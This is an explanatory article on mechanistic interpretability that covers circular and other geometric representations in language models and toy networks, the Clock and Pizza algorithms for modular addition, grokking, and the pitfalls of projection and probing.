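# Geometric structure in neural network representations, and whether findings from small networks hold in large models

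## What does it mean for a representation to have a shape?

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, and each list gives the coordinates of a point in space. Two numbers locate a point on a page, three locate a point in a room, and four thousand locate a point in a space that nobody can picture but that has much the same geometry. When researchers collect the points that a network produces for related inputs, such as the seven days of the week, the points often form a recognisable figure, such as a line, a circle or a helix. Researchers study these figures as part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the insides of trained networks to explain how they compute their outputs. The best-understood examples come from toy networks, which are small networks trained on one artificial task and studied because people can understand them almost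 completely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show some of the same figures, but it is much less clear that the figures serve the same function there.

### From text to activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the vector for "she" can include information about a name earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input.

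A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running total as the residual stream, a shared channel from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

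residual stream after layer ℓ = starting vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many weekday experiments, has 4,096. The individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the model's behavior. The rotation changes the coordinates but preserves distances and angles. So researchers have to describe what the residual stream holds by how points lie relative to one another, which is a question about shape.

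### Directions, planes and curves

The simplest shape for a concept is a direction. In 2013, researchers working on earlier language models noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If the same holds for other such pairs, one fixed vector carries male words to female ones. Adding that vector to an activation changes the concept, and measuring how far an activation extends along it detects the concept. The pattern was never as consistent as this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

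The shape formed by the weekdays needs two dimensions. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on template sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and averaged the activations for each day. This gave seven averages, or centroids, each a point in 4,096 dimensions. Seen from the right angle, they form a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, where even spacing would put them at 51.4. A single dimension would flatten the ring into a line.

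Researchers often then draw a smooth curve through the centroids. Such a curve, or a surface of the same kind, is usually called a manifold. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for several concepts in the same model and got closed loops for weekdays and months, and open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The centroids come from the model, but the curve-fitting determines the path between them.

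### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on the insides of language models starts from a simpler picture, the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into two parts. The first part holds that every concept lies along a single direction. The second holds that an activation is a sparse sum of those directions:

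activation ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

"Sparse" means that for any given input nearly all the strengths are zero. In an example from *How to track your tangent space* (2026), the activation for "Paris" might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". Without sparsity, the second part would rule nothing out, because any vector can be written as a sum if there are enough directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the condition exact by capping the number of non-zero strengths at a fixed K, out of a much larger number M of directions.

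A feature is a property that the network represents in some part of its activation space. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak version covers only some. Lee and colleagues rightly object that the weak version can't be refuted, because its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that this feature was not among the "some". The hypothesis has grown more popular anyway, from two new papers using the phrase in 2022 to 447 in 2025, by their count.

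A model presumably represents far more than 4,096 features, but 4,096 dimensions have room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent most of the time, the network could keep all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Activating one feature then also produces a weak false signal for its two neighbours (the overlap is cos 72°, about 0.31). The network's last step removes this signal by subtracting a small amount and setting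 anything negative to zero. If many features were active at once, the false signals would add up, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at a time. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The main evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which can also happen for other reasons.

The pentagon and the weekdays both form rings, but the order matters only for the weekdays. The pentagon's five features are unrelated, so any of them could sit next to any other. The need to save space does not by itself explain why the weekdays are arranged in order.

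### Linear, but not one-dimensional

Whether the weekday ring contradicts the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and for some years researchers used the word in two senses. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the superposition work, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his team's published definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In the mathematical sense, when two features are present together, the activation contains the sum of their vectors, and when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer. A feature can meet both conditions without being one-dimensional.

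A ring can meet both conditions. If day number k sits at the position (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)) in a flat plane inside the 4,096 dimensions, the model can add a vector from that plane to whatever else the activation holds, and a later layer can recover each coordinate with a weighted sum. But the ring doesn't fit along one direction. Along the direction that points at Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have the coordinate 0.62, so a later step that used only this coordinate couldn't tell them apart. Placing the days in order along a line would separate them, but it would put Sunday as far from Monday as possible. Engels and colleagues therefore call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace, and non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

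Engels and colleagues test whether a feature such as the ring is truly two-dimensional or just two ordinary features, a cosine and a sine, that happen to appear together. A feature breaks up into smaller ones if, after some rotation and shift, its parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never occur together, as with breeds of dog. A perfect circle meets neither condition. If the cosine is 0.62, the sine must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two are far from independent, and both are non-zero on most of the circle. Real activations never satisfy these conditions exactly, so the test measures a degree of "irreducibility". The weekday and month clusters in GPT-2, a small early language model, scored near the top of the thousand clusters the group examined.

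*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and rebuilds one-dimensional features. So a circle alone does not quite refute even the view that the features are one-dimensional.

Olah's conditions restrict which shapes count as linear. If a feature's strength is the length of its vector, each point on the ring extends into a ray from zero, and the rays together form something like a cone. Meaning changes around the cone, and intensity changes with distance from zero. This matches what Engels and colleagues saw in their weekday clusters, where the direction of greatest variation represented intensity and the circle appeared in the next two directions. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite a type of recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, so moving outward changes what the activation means. Olah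 thought that discovering this kind of failure of linearity would be much more serious than discovering multidimensional features. He thought most existing methods would still work with multidimensional features, but that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" without mathematical linearity.

### Tools for finding and testing shapes

Projection means viewing high-dimensional activations along a few chosen directions. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which the activations vary most.

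A probe is a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a known label from activations. A circular probe is trained to predict a position on a circle. For example, given the activations for a weekday, it predicts the cosine and sine of the angle assigned to that day.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the second part of the linear representation hypothesis. It is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns without concept labels.

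In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and record what happens to the output. An intervention meant to push behaviour along a chosen direction or curve is called steering.

### Four claims about one circle

Someone who sees the weekday ring on a screen may come away believing any of the following.

1. The shape is present in the activations.
2. The model uses the shape in producing its output.
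3. The model uses it by the same algorithm as toy networks do.
4. Points between the observed values mean something, so that halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday is a real state of the model.

People who monitor a model's internal states for signs of danger need to know that the pattern they read affects the model's behavior. Otherwise, a reassuring reading is little evidence of what the model will do next. People who hope to correct a model by moving its activations also depend on the points between the original activation and the target, because moving through points that represent nothing in the model may have unintended effects.

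Whether a structure is present in a network's representations is always relative to a choice of model, layer, dataset and feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones in its activations were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, which might suggest that the board was not linearly represented. Probes of the same network for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99 percent, so the result depended on how the researchers described the board.

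A successful probe does not show whether anything later in the network depends on what the probe found. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and only an intervention can test whether the network uses it. A representation can form without being used. For example, Engels and colleagues mention a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2 that turned out to have no causal role.

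The claim about algorithms is stronger still. Toy networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round at a fixed value as hours do on a clock, place the numbers on circles and can add them by adding angles. A language model with a ring of months could do the same to find the month six after August. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ask, "Does structure in representations imply structure in computation?", and answer no for this case. Llama 3.1 8B has the ring, but it computes 6 + 8 = 14 by its ordinary method for addition and then converts 14 to February. Engels and colleagues had earlier changed the answers of two similar models by editing their rings. That experiment shows that the ring affects the answer, but the result is compatible with either method.

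A network could compute with seven positions on a circle, one for each weekday, without ever using the points between them. In Olah's example, a model that represented midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday would provide some evidence of a continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a value of the concept. In their tests, the weekdays behaved like seven discrete states. But when Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along a similar curve much later in the same network, the model's answers shifted smoothly from each day to the next.

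## Why do small networks trained on modular addition form circles?

The modulus is the number at which modular addition wraps around (12 on a clock). The task suits research on the insides of networks because researchers can list every possible question. With a modulus of 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, each with one right answer. Researchers train a network on some of the questions and test it on the rest. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the input places token 5 between tokens 4 and 6. If the tokens end up in order around a circle, the network must have learned that order during training.

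### Grokking and the first circles

Researchers found the circles while studying grokking, a form of delayed generalisation. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks like modular addition first memorise their training questions and fail on most others. Long after the training score has reached 100%, they quite suddenly start answering the unseen questions correctly.

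In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) looked for an explanation in the embeddings, the starting vectors the network learns for its tokens. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and used PCA to view the 53 embeddings at several stages of training. They saw no pattern while the network was only memorising, but the points formed a circle when it reached perfect accuracy on unseen questions.

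To explain why an orderly arrangement would help, they used a simpler network that adds the two embeddings and uses an MLP to compute the answer from the sum. Suppose the training questions include 6 + 8 = 14 in ordinary addition. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, the four embeddings form a parallelogram. The MLP then gets the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so the network answers 5 + 9 correctly without having trained on it. If every such set of four embeddings forms a parallelogram, the numbers are evenly spaced along a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that the network would need to train on about 40% of the possible questions to settle on the line, and trained networks showed a jump at about the same fraction.

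Modular addition can't work in quite this way. Equal steps along a line never return to their starting point, so the only arrangement that satisfies every modular parallelogram has all the numbers at a single point. A circle comes close to satisfying them. The midpoints of pairs with the same sum all lie on one straight line through the centre, though not at the same point. An MLP can learn to give the same answer all along that line. Liu and colleagues mentioned an MLP of this sort, with regions shaped like pizza slices, as a case that their theory did not yet cover.

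The timing of the circle suggests that it matters, but this evidence is only correlational, and showing that a network uses its circles requires intervening on the network. Liu and colleagues also noted that PCA can miss structure, which makes it hard to show that a network generalises only when structure exists.

### A one-layer transformer taken apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It had a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it for 40,000 passes over a random 30% of the questions, about 3,800. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. The network soon answered the training questions correctly, and it generalised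 to the others after around 10,000 passes.

They analysed the embeddings with a Fourier transform instead of PCA. Any list of 113 values can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves, each completing a whole number of cycles, k, from 1 to 56 over the list. This number is the wave's frequency. If the embeddings contain both a cosine and a sine at frequency k, they place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113. At k = 1 the numbers go round the circle in their ordinary order. At k = 14 each number is 14/113 of a turn past the one before, so the order around the circle is different.

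Random embeddings contain a little of every frequency. In the trained network, only six of the 56 frequencies were notably large, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network had arranged the same numbers on five circles at once, one for each frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then deleted frequencies from the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five greatly increased the error (the loss), while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been mostly noise. They did a similar test on the MLP's activations, where the cosines and sines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing.

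### The Clock

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed has since become known as the Clock. Take one frequency k and a modulus p, and write θa for the angle 2πka/p. First, the embeddings turn a and b into points on a circle:

a → (cos θa, sin θa)  and  b → (cos θb, sin θb)

Next, the network adds the angles. It has only the cosines and sines to work with, but two school identities give the cosine and sine of the total:

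cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

Finally, the network compares the total with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos(θa + θb − θc) = cos(θa + θb) cos θc + sin(θa + θb) sin θc

For any given c, cos θc and sin θc are fixed numbers, so the last step is just a weighted sum, which the output layer can do. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Adding up the results for all the frequencies, each with some strength A, gives the final score:

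score of c = sum over k of Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The basic reason a circle suits this task is that angles wrap round, so the network can compute the remainder without a separate step.

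In Nanda and colleagues' network, a sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

A single circle would give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. Modulo 113 with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and each of its neighbours scores 0.998. The network's probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so it would have to multiply every score by more than 3,000 to give the right answer a probability of 99%. That would require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

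Choosing another frequency makes a different wrong answer score almost as high as the right one. At k = 20, the right answer's neighbour is 64 degrees away and scores about 0.44. But 20 × 17 = 340, which is one more than three times 113, so the number 17 places from the right answer is next to it on the circle and scores 0.998. Using several circles solves this, because an answer that is close on one is usually far away on another. If the five frequencies from the trained network counted equally, the right answer would score 5, its immediate neighbours about −2, and the strongest wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, about 2.6. Multiplying the scores by 3 would then be enough for 99% certainty.

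Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested this on a different network by removing all but a few of its circles. With one circle left, the network couldn't do the task. With two, its loss was still high, and with three, it was close to zero.

### What happens during the delay

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network would use, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its results on unseen questions barely changed. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the error on unseen questions dropped only then.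 So the sudden improvement in grokking comes after the circles have formed. Presumably the memorised material had been outweighing the correct answers.

Weight decay favours the circles because they solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting). Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. That account correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

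Circles can form without the delay, though. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the errors on training and unseen questions fell together. Liu and colleagues saw grokking as a sign of badly tuned settings and eliminated it with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on every possible question modulo 23, leaving no unseen questions, and each neuron still learned a single-frequency wave.

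### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply cos θa by cos θb. A standard MLP can't directly multiply two inputs, but attention can, because it scales information from one token by a weight that can depend on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this option by fixing the attention weights at a constant, so that the attention layer could only combine the two numbers in equal proportions. They trained the network on addition modulo 59, and it still learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy.

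Their explanation starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos((θa − θb)/2) × (cos((θa + θb)/2), sin((θa + θb)/2))

The second factor is a direction at half the sum of the two angles. The first factor only changes the midpoint's distance from the centre and sometimes flips it to the opposite side. For 8 and 6 modulo 12, the midpoint lies at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, and its midpoint lies at 30°, exactly opposite 210°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is the reason for the name Pizza.

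The network still has to double the angle, but for this it needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ordinary MLP neurons can compute an absolute value, one for the positive side and one for the negative. The resulting score at one frequency is:

Pizza score of c ≈ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the factor is zero and the method fails. For example, modulo 12, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Extra circles also help here, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

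The embeddings form a circle whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so you can't tell from a plot which one it uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured whether the score of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b, as it does in the Pizza. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains everything, the network with constant attention scored 0.17 and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. They also measured whether a small change to the embedding of a affects the output in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b, as it should in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. When they reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

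They then trained many networks with settings between constant and ordinary attention, and saw a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Wider networks switched at a higher level of attention.

The same experiments suggest that circles are not inevitable. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks add. They counted embeddings as circular only if the four main directions of variation were almost pure waves, so some of the rejected networks may have had rougher circles.

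### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different. They downloaded the original trained networks and looked at a later stage, the inputs to the MLP neurons. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, these inputs should form a circle, with all pairs that share a sum at the same point. If it had only averaged the two embeddings, they should fill a disc. The researchers grouped the neurons by frequency and ran PCA on one group from each network. In both networks the inputs formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variation.

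They also have a theorem. Suppose the input to each neuron is one wave in a plus one wave in b, at the same frequency:

input = cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ′)

The inputs for all pairs (a, b) form the Pizza's disc if the shifts φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions if the shifts are independent of each other. The Clock's circle can't arise at this stage. Flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as part of one family. The torus appeared in MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Across 703 trained models, the shifts were distributed almost identically in networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention.

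This is good evidence about the middle of the calculation. The beginning and end are not in dispute, since both algorithms start from circular embeddings and finish with scores built from cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The deletions by Nanda and colleagues show that the network uses the five frequencies, but they don't settle which algorithm it runs, because the Clock and the Pizza both use those frequencies.

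The Clock may not disappear altogether. The theorem rules it out only if the neurons' inputs have the assumed form, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with ordinary attention a few neurons also receive a wave in a + b, which is what the Clock's multiplication would produce. They describe attention as acting like a weak non-linear layer. When they recomputed the two older measurements over all possible inputs, the one based on small changes to the embeddings still separated the two kinds of network quite strongly on average, though individual networks overlapped. From these numbers alone, I think the networks probably combine the two methods, mostly averaging but also doing some multiplication where attention allows it.

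McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for agreement at a more general level. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows when a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

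A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a circle can narrow down the candidates in a similar way. At frequency k = 20, the numbers close to the right answer on the circle are those that differ from it by 17, 34 and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency picks out a different set, and the right answer is the number in all of them.

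They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of settings. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed that pattern closely. But they acknowledge that their description is general enough to include both the Clock and the Pizza. It therefore doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, since two networks can share this strategy and still carry out the steps differently.

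### Which frequencies remain

For a prime modulus, no frequency is better than any other, because renumbering the tokens turns each circle into any of the others. Which frequencies a network keeps therefore depends largely on its random starting weights. The networks that Ding and colleagues trained ended with three to five circles. They trained repeatedly from the same starting embeddings, randomising the rest of the network each time, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial size and how often it remained. When they enlarged one frequency well beyond the others before training, it remained almost every time. Initial growth mattered too, and a simple classifier using size and growth predicted the outcome for 84% of frequencies. Occasionally a frequency that had started near zero came back, which they couldn't explain. Networks with larger embeddings kept more circles.

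He and colleagues proved a version of this for single neurons in a simplified setting. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts largest, and whose waves in the input and output weights are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the rest until it dominates. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency pattern for a wider class of wrap-round additions. However, Memana's *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on one frequency.

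### Other tasks and other networks

Hiroki Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on modular polynomials, including multiplication, and reported in 2024 that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear selection. This suggested that the circles disappear for multiplication, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that Furuta and colleagues had put the numbers in the wrong order.

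Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Replacing each number with its exponent therefore turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition modulo 6. Nguyen used the same reordering to analyse a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. In ordinary order, its embeddings had no dominant frequencies. In order of exponent, they had four, and 97% of the MLP neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. About 80% of the random starts gave this result. The circles were present in either case, but could not be detected with the numbers in their usual order.

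Other tasks require other shapes. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine pairs of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Adding angles can't work for this task because the order of the two inputs matters. The researchers concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In modular addition the corresponding matrices are rotations, so the circle is a special case of the same method. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently followed this general method but differed in which matrices they used, and called this weak universality. But the general method is disputed, because McCracken and colleagues report that later researchers analyzed networks trained under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the rearrangements into subsets.

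Circles also appear in diffusion models, a very different kind of network that produces images by gradually removing noise. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used pictures of the letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22 and trained a model to draw the letter for the sum of two others. With one fixed picture per letter, the model grokked. PCA showed a circle in its attention layer, and four of the eleven possible frequencies dominated. At the input to the MLP, products of waves in a and b had mostly replaced waves in a or b alone. The Clock requires this multiplication, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found only averaging at the same stage in most neurons. So attention can apparently perform more of the computation in some networks than in others.

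### What makes the circles so clean

Four conditions help to explain why these circles are so regular, and a language model meets none of them fully.

First, the network has only one task. Its embeddings don't have to hold information for anything else, and its error depends only on modular sums. A language model that adds numbers with something like the Clock has to use the same residual stream for everything else it represents.

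The task is also exactly symmetrical. Adding 1 to both a and the answer turns any correct sum into another correct sum, and every number appears equally often in the full set of questions. No number is special, so even spacing around a circle is a natural result. Words such as "Monday" and "Friday" lack this symmetry in ordinary text because they differ in frequency and in the words around them, even though calendar questions also wrap around.

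Weight decay matters most when the network sees only part of the data, because memorising is then a real alternative. It also concentrates the embeddings on a few frequencies. In Nanda and colleagues' network, this concentration became much stronger during the final phase of training, when weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

Finally, the training questions cover the whole task. Even a random 30% of the pairs modulo 113 combines each number with dozens of others. Liu and colleagues found that with too few questions, the data no longer determine a single arrangement, and the network can fit its training set without forming any regular shape.

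## How do projection and probing find shapes, and how can each mislead?

A toy network trained on addition modulo 113 has one fixed embedding for each number, so researchers can look for circles by examining 113 vectors. In a language model, the activation for "Monday" changes with the rest of the sentence, and most of the variation across its 4,096 dimensions is unrelated to weekdays. Researchers therefore have to choose a few directions before they can see any shape. Projection methods choose the directions along which the activations vary most, and probes choose the directions that best predict a label. Either method can miss a real circle or show a spurious one.

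### Projection

To project the weekdays, researchers collect the activations at the days' names in one layer and subtract the overall average. PCA then finds the direction w, a vector of length 1, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

variance along w = average over all activations x of (w · (x − mean))²

The dot means multiplying each coordinate of the activation by the matching coordinate of w and adding the results. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that the second component is the direction perpendicular to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A plot of the first two components is the flat view that preserves the most variance.

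PCA doesn't use the names of the days. Researchers need them only to colour the points, or to average the activations for each day before running PCA on the seven centroids. Averaging first makes PCA show what varies most between days rather than between sentences.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from distances instead of coordinates. The seven days of the week form 21 pairs, and MDS places seven points on a page so that the distances between them match the 21 original distances as closely as possible. Classical MDS makes a table of squared distances, subtracts the row and column averages, and takes the main directions of what is left. If the distances are straight-line distances between activations, this gives the same picture as PCA. The two methods differ when researchers use another kind of distance.

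### Probing

A probe needs labels from the start. For a quantity such as a year, a linear probe has one weight for each dimension plus a constant, the intercept, and training picks the values that minimise the squared error:

sum over all examples of (w · x + b − year)²

For a yes-or-no label, a logistic probe turns the same weighted sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and training makes the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible. (Formally, it minimises the sum of their negative logarithms.)

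A circular probe is two linear probes trained together. Number the days from 0 to 6, and give day k the target (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). Engels and colleagues chose the probe P that minimises

sum over all prompts of ‖P x − (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))‖²

where k is the day in the prompt and the double bars stand for length. So the error is the squared distance on the page between where the probe puts an activation and where that day belongs. A Fourier probe for numbers has the same form, with 7 replaced by whatever period the researchers want to test. With a period of 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 all have the same target.

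Projection can fail to show a ring that exists, while a probe can show one that doesn't, because researchers specify the ring shape and each day's place on it before they train the probe.

### Seven points fit any circle

Suppose researchers average the activations for each day and train a circular probe on the seven centroids. The cosine half of the probe has to satisfy seven equations, one for each day. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 weights and an intercept, or 4,097 unknowns, so there are infinitely many exact solutions unless the centroids are arranged in some unusual way. The same is true of the sine half. Even six dimensions would be enough for an exact fit, since six weights and an intercept make seven unknowns.

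Such a probe is easy to build by hand. If the seven centroids all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, every day is equally far from every other day, so there is no order to discover. The cosine half of the probe is the sum of the centroids, each multiplied by the cosine you want for that day. The sine half is built the same way. When you apply the probe to Monday's centroid, the terms for the other six days are zero because of the right angles, which leaves exactly the position you chose for Monday. All seven days land on a perfect heptagon.

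This construction produces a perfect heptagon for any ordering of the days, including alphabetical order, which puts Friday next to Monday and Monday next to Saturday. So a circle fitted to seven centroids in the full activation space is no evidence that the model arranges the days in a circle.

Using more values does little to prevent spurious fits while the model has more dimensions than values. The centroids of the numbers from 0 to 99 give a hundred equations for 4,097 unknowns, so a Fourier probe can fit them perfectly at a period of 10, 7, or 7.3.

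### Checks on a fitted circle

The usual remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Engels and colleagues trained their probes on the five largest principal components to avoid overfitting. But a probe with five weights and an intercept has six unknowns for seven equations, so it can nearly always fit seven centroids closely. If the centroids were scattered at random, the best-fitting circle would account for 5/6 of the variation in the targets on average, or 83%. With two components the figure drops to 2/6, or 33%, so a good fit is much stronger evidence of a circle. The risk is lower for the twelve months, where five components would account for only 5/11 of the variation by chance, or 45%.

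Researchers can also test the probe on sentences it was not trained on. This test is necessary, but passing it is little evidence of how the model arranges the days, because a probe can pass whenever the model distinguishes them consistently. If each day's activations differ reliably from the others', a probe trained on the alphabetical heptagon will put the days in alphabetical order in new sentences too.

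A stricter test is to train the probe on six days and see where it puts the seventh, say Wednesday. If the days lie on a ring, Wednesday should land between Tuesday and Thursday. In the example with seven perpendicular centroids, the probe with the smallest weights would put Wednesday one sixth of a radius from the centre of the circle, on the side opposite its correct position.

Another common control is to shuffle the labels, either among individual sentences or among whole days. Shuffling among sentences destroys all information about the day, so a probe that still does well on new sentences has something wrong with it. Swapping whole days, so that every "Monday" sentence gets Thursday's position, keeps the information and changes only the order. This tests the ring, because the calendar order should fit better than other orders.

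The cleanest check of the order uses distances in the full residual stream, without a probe. Gupta and colleagues measured the distances between the centroids for the seven days and found that the shortest round trip through all of them followed the calendar. There are 360 possible round trips (720 orders for the six days after Monday, halved because direction doesn't matter), so a random arrangement would pass about once in 360 times. For the twelve months there are 19,958,400 possible round trips, which makes luck a very poor explanation.

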